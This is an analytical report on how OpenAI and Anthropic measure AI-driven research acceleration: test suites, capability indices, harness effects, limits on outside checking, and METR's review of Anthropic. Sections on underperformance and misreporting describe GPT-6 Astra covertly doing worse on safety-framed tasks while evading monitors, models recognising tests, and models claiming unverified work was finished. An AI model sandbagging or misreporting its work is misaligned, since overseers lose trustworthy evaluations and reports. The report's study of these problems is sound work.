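OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. Astra is the first model meeting the threshold that OpenAI has deployed externally, but an unreleased model may have met it earlier. For this threshold, an internal model matters at least as much as a released one because it would speed up OpenAI's own researchers.

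The company based its assessment on five tests in two stages.

| Test | Stage | What the model does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Reads the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Identifying the cause |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Writes a kernel, a small program for one calculation, to run on an OpenAI chip | Running faster than a reference program with the same output |
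| NanoGPT | Secondary | Changes how a small language model trains from scratch | Reaching a set level of prediction accuracy in less time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Trains an existing language model further for one task, on a fixed budget | A better result on that task |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Trains and refines a model on data from a competition | A high rank against reference solutions, on held-out data |

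The initial tests each isolate one skill, while the secondary ones require a model to run a series of training experiments. The initial stage is probably a screen that takes fewer resources to run, and the secondary stage a fuller test that is closer to a research engineer's daily work.

KernelGen is unusually hard to prepare for from public material because its kernels are for OpenAI's own chip. Models have been trained on a great deal of code for Nvidia's processors but presumably much less for OpenAI's hardware, so a good kernel is less likely to be memorised. The debugging test has a similar advantage because the failed experiments come from inside the company. NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, by contrast, derive from public tests that agents elsewhere have attempted many times.

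OpenAI's test suite has changed a good deal in a year. In December 2025, OpenAI used four tests for GPT-5.2. In OpenAI PRs, the model had to reproduce code changes that the company's engineers had made, and in PaperBench it had to rebuild published research from scratch. In OPQA, it had to diagnose problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The fourth test was MLE-Bench, and the suite still includes a revised version of it.

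In three of those four tests, somebody already had the answer, whether a working code change, a published result or a known fault. Internal Research Debugging still works this way. But KernelGen, NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite have no fixed answer, and the model can keep improving its result until its budget runs out. Such tests are closer to research and take longer to saturate.

An intermediate version of the suite accompanied GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The Decoder lists its tasks as debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. OpenAI combined the results into a single "RSI index", on which Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. The index is good for ranking models, but the 16.2 points could come from a moderate gain on every test or a very large gain on one. Prime Intellect points out that OpenAI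 gave the model one H100 for less than a day for the NanoGPT part. The strongest agent in Prime Intellect's own, much longer runs made about half of its progress after the first day, so a short test can underestimate what a model would achieve in a real project.

### How five scores become one decision

None of the five tests directly measures whether a model has reached the High threshold. A model might write excellent kernels and still be less useful than a mid-career engineer who can question a plan or notice that an experiment is pointless. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, therefore has to judge what the scores imply. In April 2025, when OpenAI first applied the current version of its framework, the group reviewed the test results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached High in any category.

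Zvi calls GPT-6.2's NanoGPT result a "huge jump" and thinks the tests are too narrow on their own but good enough when combined with experience of using the models inside the company. Several tests clearly separated Astra from Sol, but the two models were almost level on OpenAI's general index of ability, which combines many benchmarks. A company that relied on the index alone would have had little reason to put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

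OpenAI has also asked its researchers a question very close to the threshold itself. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If the 28 were a random sample, the true share would very probably be above 80%, so the small sample matters less than how OpenAI chose the respondents and what they imagined when they answered. A busy researcher might prefer the latest model because it doesn't need managing, even if the engineer would do better research.

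METR raised similar doubts about a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

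Test scores can also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Such a model can score too high or too low, but a low score is more dangerous here because it could lead a developer to classify the model as below a threshold it has actually crossed. There is no evidence that this happened with Sol, but OpenAI cannot rule it out from the test scores alone.

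### Success on real research tasks

Every test in the suite is a substitute for the work OpenAI wants done. The company can also examine that work directly, because its researchers now delegate much of it to coding agents that leave records. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that the agents' estimated success rate had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

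In its September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a human would take, which was estimated without timing anyone. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and its trend chart left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can shift the reported success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 47 clearly fail and 13 are uncertain. The reported rate is 40/87, or 46%, but the true rate would be 40% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 53% if they had all succeeded. Failures that look like successes are harder to deal with. The GPT-6.2 card reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. A classifier that relies heavily on an agent's own account would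 overstate the success rates of such models.

The mix of tasks matters even more. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

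Because success rates differ so much between types of task, the average can rise even if agents don't improve. If a tenth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing code for running models, the rates above would give an overall success rate of about 30%. If monitoring grew to four tenths, the overall rate would be about 47%. Changes in the tasks can also hide some of the models' improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, and this would happen if the work within each time band became harder. Publishing a separate trend for each type of task would resolve most of this uncertainty.

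Tasks that an agent completes "on its own" also exclude those on which it succeeds with help. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Most of the practical benefit could therefore come from work that doesn't count as autonomous.

OpenAI's report also covers research inputs and outputs. The median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day in October at the prices customers pay, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Infobae reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, or about eight per working day for someone who works five days a week. That was eleven times as many as in May. These figures show how much researchers use agents but not how much they get from them, since a long, fruitless session costs as much as a productive one.

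OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers didn't actually have to give anything up, so I would treat the numbers as a sign of enthusiasm more than a measurement of uplift.

The most informative part may be what researchers told OpenAI about where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they named, though models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all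 the ideas behind both models. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern the choice of what to try, which the five tests don't measure.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic attempts to cover all of its AI research with one number. Its R&D Automation Index rates work on Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5, and the 26% that Claude "leads" is the share at level 4. The figure describes August 2026, though Anthropic published it in September, and in February it had been below 1%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

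Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, so it covers more work than OpenAI's success rates, which include only tasks that people handed to an agent. If researchers never ask Claude to choose a project's direction, success rates can't show how often it would fail, but the task can still count in the index as work that people do alone.

The underlying change may have been less abrupt than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. Level 4 is a threshold on a continuous scale, so if a large amount of work was just below it in February, a modest improvement would move much of that work above it at once. The average level of all tasks, or the full distribution across the six levels, would show how quickly work was moving up the scale. The result also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and how much weight it gives each one, since a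 day spent choosing a research direction may matter more than a month of routine experiments.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company believes any leading developer could build the same index from its own data, with a third party to validate it. That would at least allow comparison between companies if they used the same task list and weights.

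The index was one of three measures that Anthropic proposed. The second is oversight of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. The third measure is how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

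### A test of speeding up training code

Anthropic also runs fixed tests on new models. In the one closest to NanoGPT, the model receives code that trains a small language model using only CPUs, and has to make the code run faster. In its system cards, Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of skilled human work. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026.

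How much a 52-fold speedup matters for AI research depends on how slow the starting code was. Untuned code leaves room for many easy speedups, and these multiply, so three changes that each make a program four times as fast make it 64 times as fast together. The code that trains a commercial model has had years of tuning, and a few per cent more speed would be a good result. The test is still useful for comparing models, because they all start from the same program. It is no longer useful for telling whether a model matches a day of human work, because models now score far above the fourfold mark.

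### How benchmark scores become a rate of progress

A threshold like "dramatic acceleration" requires a measure of progress over years, and no single benchmark stays useful that long. Older tests become too easy, and newer ones have no results for older models. Anthropic therefore uses AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

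The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the expected score p of a model on a benchmark is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose a is 0.1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170. A model that scores 73% on the easier one has an ability of about 160, and so does a model that scores 27% on the harder one, although the two models never took the same test.

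Nobody knows the tests' difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the models' abilities by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This works only if enough models have taken both easy and hard tests to link the two ends of the scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the method for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the fit works even when many results are missing. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, adds that Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Because relatively few results connect the two sets, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

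To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's index score against its date, then fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. The acceleration is the second line's slope divided by the first's. For example, a change from 10 points a year to 19 gives an acceleration of 1.9. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated a ratio of this kind for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

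The interval is wide because the lines are fitted to few models, and the estimate depends on which ones the analyst includes. By Zvi's account, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and a card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Adding recent unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic defined as "dramatic acceleration" in 2025, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's definition measured progress in effective computing power against the average for 2018 to 2024, while the index ratio measures it in index points against March 2024 to October 2025.

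It is also unclear whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Near the top of a benchmark, a tiny difference in score adds many points. If *a* is 0.1, going from 98% to 99% adds about 7 points, as much as going from 50% to 67%. On a 200-question test, the first gain takes two more correct answers and the second takes 34. The index uses many benchmarks, which reduces the effect of such errors, but it needs a steady supply of hard tests. Anthropic's hard tests are mostly its own, so its choice of which tests to add can influence the slope.

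Even a perfectly measured slope shows only one company's progress. Zvi suggests that Anthropic's steeper line may partly reflect catching up, since its models used to trail OpenAI's on the public index and are now level with them. For example, a leading company might gain a steady 14 points a year while a rival gains the same amount from 10 points behind. If the rival then catches up within a year, it gains 24 points that year, 1.7 times its former rate, even though the frontier has not sped up.

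OpenAI has its own index, built from public and internal tests. It rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to TechRadar, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, a far smaller difference than the near-doubling at Anthropic. But the two rates come from different sets of benchmarks, so their ratio does not measure acceleration as Anthropic's does.

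### Prediction loss as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure for all developers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI tracks how well its models predict held-out text and code, using the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same quantity as pre-training loss. Lower scores are better. On the company's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

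This measure involves no agent or harness, so there is no grader to exploit and elicitation hardly matters. It also tracks the stage of training that is most expensive for benchmarks to test at full scale. But nobody can use it to predict which abilities a model will have. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

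To compare their figures, companies would have to measure loss on the same text. They would also need to measure it per byte rather than per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. Once many developers had the text, some of it would probably leak into training data.

Loss also measures progress without showing what caused it. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Still, Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not pass until they can monitor their models better.

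### What is open to the public

The table shows what an outsider could use to repeat each measurement. "Available" means customers can use the model, but its weights are private. "Mixed" means the measurement also covers, or may cover, unreleased models. "Private" means anything the company is not known to have released.

| Measure | Tasks or data | Model | Harness | Raw results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
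| OpenAI: Internal Research Debugging | Private | Available | Private | Private |
| OpenAI: KernelGen 1P | Private, and needs an OpenAI chip | Available | Private | Private |
| OpenAI: NanoGPT | Public original, OpenAI's own set-up | Available | Private | Private |
| OpenAI: PostTrainBench Lite | Public original, altered version | Available | Public for the original | Private |
| OpenAI: MLE-Bench Revised | Public original, altered version | Available | Public for the original | Private |
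| OpenAI: success on real research tasks | Private | Mixed | Private | Private, with rates published |
| OpenAI: prediction loss | Private | Mixed | None needed | Private, with some values published |
| Anthropic: share of research Claude leads | Private, rated on a public scale | Mixed | Private | Private, with shares published |
| Anthropic: speeding up training code | Private | Mixed | Private | Private, with averages published |
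| Anthropic: AECI | Mostly private, combined by a public method | Mixed | Varies by benchmark | Mostly private |

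## Why can outsiders seldom check a developer's internal score?

Outsiders cannot exactly repeat any of the ten measurements in that table, because each depends on tasks, records or software that the developer has kept private. The missing information also often prevents them from comparing one developer with another or judging what a score implies about AI research.

### Private tasks and unpublished measures

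When a developer keeps its tasks private, outsiders can't repeat the test, audit it for faulty problems, or judge what its score means. For example, outsiders can't see the failed experiments in OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging test, so they can't tell whether the causes were subtle or obvious, or whether the grader accepts every correct explanation. Such doubts are reasonable even about a careful developer's test, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many faulty problems.

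A developer's decision about a capability threshold can also depend on evidence that it doesn't publish. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains why Anthropic decided in June that the model behind both had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's reasons were that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

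Anthropic based its claim about pace on its capability index, automated tests and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. It did not publish the internal measures. The automated tests had become weak evidence because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. The main published evidence was therefore the index, which draws mostly on private benchmarks, although METR also tested the model and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's.

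For the claim about replacing researchers, Anthropic published examples of mistakes from 886 everyday uses of the model. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. It once told a user that it had tested a reporting tool from end to end, but the tool failed as soon as the user ran it. Readers can decide whether a competent researcher would make such a mistake, but they would need the whole sample, including the model's best work, to judge how close the model came to replacing one.

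### The model that outsiders can test

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released, and a released model may behave differently from the one in the developer's own tests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The public got Fable 5, which comes with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen each request. The classifiers block requests on certain topics or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could test the model with or without these safeguards.

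DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that Vals AI, an outside evaluator, recorded for Fable 5 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Because refusals affect both scores, neither measures the model that Anthropic's own researchers use.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, declined to test Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic keeps users' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect misuse and will not train on it, but ARC Prize would have had to trust the company on this.

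Outsiders can also lose access to a model. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after their release, and later restored them. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive. During the suspension, the public could not repeat any test of either model.

### The limits on help with building AI

One of Fable 5's safeguards affects tests of AI research. When Anthropic released the model, it announced that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with building the most advanced language models, such as work on pre-training pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it at length. The company planned to weaken the answers by altering prompts, steering the model's internal activity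 or making small changes to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not intend to tell users when it happened.

An evaluator could therefore have asked Fable 5 to improve a training system and recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had weakened the answers. The limits covered a narrow set of tasks, so a small test such as PostTrainBench might not have triggered them, but the evaluator could not have checked whether it had, because the intervention was invisible.

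The policy of hiding the restriction lasted about a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected, and that Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. Anthropic did not lift the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, and that developers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal.

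The limits were still in force in autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they apply to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and cover a few kinds of work, including distributed training, chip design and writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. If an outsider built a test like OpenAI's KernelGen, Fable might refuse the tasks, or an Opus model might do them instead.

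When limits are visible, an evaluator can at least separate the two models' work. In June, this meant searching the logs, because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

### One model in two harnesses

If developers don't disclose their harnesses and budgets, outsiders can't fairly compare their scores, even on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3, though not a benchmark of RSI, shows how much the harness can matter. An agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions, and it scores higher if it needs fewer moves. The ARC Prize Foundation ran one model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses and published both sets of results.

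In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
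|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At maximum reasoning effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

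Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, eight times Sol's score, but about 37 of the 92 points between the two headline figures came from the change in Astra's set-up.

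OpenAI had shown in July that the harness was also lowering Sol's score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its models were trained with them and customers use them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to test every company's model the same way. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things, so readers need to know which settings produced a score.

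Scores on tests of AI research also depend on the harness. On PostTrainBench, one model scored very differently in two harnesses. If two companies each reported 60% on a private research test without describing their harnesses, outsiders couldn't tell which had the better model. Undisclosed budgets also make scores hard to compare, because an agent given a week may beat a better one given only a day.

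A disagreement between a developer's results and an outsider's is therefore hard to interpret. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did 10% to 20% better than Sol on OpenAI's specialised tests, but that both scored 61 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The two organisations used different tests and settings, so both results could be accurate, though they may also be contradictory, which is how Live Science treats them.

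### Missing runs and the cost of repeating them

A developer, like an agent, may report only its best run, so readers can't judge its score without knowing how many runs it made. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, and the published version put it at 99.9%. The two figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort. Because ARC Prize published all six results with the adapter, anyone can calculate that the best was only 1.6 points above their average, so the choice of setting made little difference to the score.

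Readers couldn't check Astra's rate of invented facts, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2.0% after launch and then changed back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under slightly different conditions in search of a higher score. With a list of the runs and their settings, readers could tell whether Reuel and Hardy were right.

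Missing explanations can also make an outside benchmark hard to interpret. Vals AI lists identical results and costs for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on two of its tasks without saying why, so those rows are not good evidence about how the two models compare.

Even with full access to the tasks and the model, few outsiders could afford to repeat much of a developer's testing. The twelve runs in the ARC-AGI-3 table, which cover only one model on one benchmark, cost about $359,000 in total. Model use for GPT-6 Astra's single attempt at the four Vals tasks cost $3,038. Ten attempts, enough to give a rough idea of the variation, would cost about $30,000, and the post-training task alone would also need 4,800 processor-hours.

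At commercial scale, independent checks are almost impossible because they cost too much. If a company reports that its agents found a better way to pre-train its largest model, only an organisation with similar hardware could repeat the experiment, and most of these are competitors. Outsiders would also depend on the company to report failures. Anthropic, for example, chose to disclose that a method devised by Claude agents for supervising stronger models didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

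### Incentives in both directions

The difficulty of checking scores matters more because a high score can attract customers and investors. Developers often publish scores when they have something to sell. Goldman notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially to go public. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the company's value at the time at $965 billion.

For tests tied to a capability threshold, a developer can instead have an incentive to score low. Crossing the threshold may oblige the company to add security and monitoring, or even to pause development. A score just below the threshold avoids that expense and delay.

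A company could act on either incentive without falsifying anything. Suppose its policy set a threshold of 80% on a test that behaved like ARC-AGI-3. At maximum effort, the same model would score well below the threshold in the standard harness and well above it with the adapter, and both results would be accurate. The company could report the higher score in its launch announcement and use the lower one for its safety decision. Outsiders could detect this only if the company described both set-ups.

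A result that goes against a developer's interests deserves more trust than one that suits them. When OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for self-improvement, it also strengthened its internal security, and Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* credits the company with openly admitting the result. But the classification shows customers that the model is useful for AI research, so OpenAI also had a reason to report it.

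### Models that work below their ability

Even a developer that wants an accurate score may not get one, because a model may recognise a test or put in less effort than it could. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it.

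The wording of an evaluator's instructions can change a score even when the technical work stays the same. Two groups that test the same research skill might get different results because one mentions safety in its instructions. If the tasks are private, readers can't see the wording.

The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, found its tests less informative because the model so often noticed that it was being tested.

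Developers have better tools than outsiders for spotting either problem. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5 for signs that it had detected that it was being tested, including signs absent from its written answers, which requires access to the weights. Outsiders often can't even read a model's full reasoning. For example, ARC Prize's adapter preserved Astra's reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize could not read. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's reduced effort, so a developer's assurance that a model performed as well as it could is not conclusive.

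### How far the reasons for secrecy reach

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. One is that published tasks may leak into training data, so it makes sense to withhold the tasks and their solutions. But this risk is no reason to withhold the number of tasks, the time limit, the number of attempts or the variation between runs, since none of these would help a model find an answer. A developer could also publish a few sample tasks, or release a whole set once it stops using it.

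Keeping a test secret doesn't fully prevent contamination. The company that writes a private test also trains the model, and material from its codebase or records could accidentally enter the training data. Outsiders can't check whether the company has kept the test material out of the training data.

Competition is another reason. Rivals would learn what OpenAI had tried from a set of its failed experiments, and they could learn how its chip works from detailed kernel tasks. Anthropic also cites national security for the limits on Fable 5. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies have an advantage in AI chips and the software that runs them, and that it doesn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

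These concerns apply more to technical details than to a general description of how a company ran a test. In its July article, OpenAI explained which two settings had tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score and urged others to use them. OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so, since it sells the product that includes those settings, but the article shows that a developer can explain an important part of its harness without revealing its research.

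Anthropic also limits Fable 5's help because it worries about speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks but who may have weaker safeguards. The same concern could justify keeping a new training method secret, because any competent developer could copy it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still lets its own staff use its best model for such work, so the most advanced systems keep improving and the company's lead grows. In reply, Anthropic would have to argue that it handles the risks better than its rivals, which outsiders can't assess without more information about what happens inside the company.

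Concern about speeding up rivals is a weak reason to withhold measurements. If Anthropic revealed that AI had made its research 1.4 times as fast, for example, rivals wouldn't learn how to achieve the same speedup. They might decide to spend more on research agents, but Anthropic has already published more striking figures, including an eightfold increase in code per engineer. Three months after the June system card, it also published the share of its research that Claude leads, which suggests that companies can disclose such numbers when they want to.

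Outside evaluators also withhold parts of their tests, so readers can't fully repeat them either. Vals AI labels its RSI Index "Proprietary", P-Zero Research doesn't release the tasks in TasteVal, and ARC Prize restricts access to the games it uses for official scores. But these evaluators can give several companies' models the same tasks, and they have no capability threshold of their own to stay below. Vals AI also names the harness for every entry, describes the hardware and time limits, and gives the cost of nearly every attempt, while keeping the finance questions for its final test private. A developer could publish the same details about its own tests without revealing the tasks.

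## What have reviewers with inside access established?

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records. After eleven weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping to build them. This is the clearest outside evidence that AI is speeding up a leading company's research. But before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the argument.

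### What METR could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the report, the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people.

METR's reviewers had benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient pre-training and reinforcement learning had become over time. The rest of METR's list, quoted by Zvi, includes the computing power used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents and documents that credit particular staff with particular advances. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined to supply information in a few cases.

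Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help probably kept METR from misreading unfamiliar records, but it also meant that METR was better able to catch a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning than a gap in the data it received.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

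### How firm the doubling is

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is less precise than this interval. It thinks the rate has roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The wider range makes sense because the interval for the index can't account for every choice an analyst makes, such as which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

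The recent part of the trend depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that they finished training between July and October.

The earlier part of the trend is uncertain too. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR considered two explanations. One is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. For example, if Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year before October 2025 but the index showed only 10, a later rate of 19 would give a ratio of 1.9 when the true ratio was 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like acceleration.

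METR's staff did not expect to find an acceleration as marked as a doubling, because improvements usually get harder to find and progress had depended on ever more computing power. Most of those who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, although some disagreement remained. Their initial scepticism makes the conclusion more credible.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

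METR had Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the index to accelerate. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, and more computing power generally makes better models, but steady growth can't explain why the trend became steeper. If each doubling of training computing power adds the same number of points to the index, and computing power doubles every six months, the index rises in a straight line. Computing power would have to double every three months to make that line twice as steep.

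This is one of METR's firmest findings, but it covers only training. Companies also use computing power for experiments, and having more of it could speed up research even if AI agents contributed nothing.

Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. A series of one-off gains could still have sustained the acceleration, for example if new staff helped in the spring and new data in the summer. METR could look for such a pattern because it had records of hiring and of who had contributed what, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, so readers can't see how METR ruled it out.

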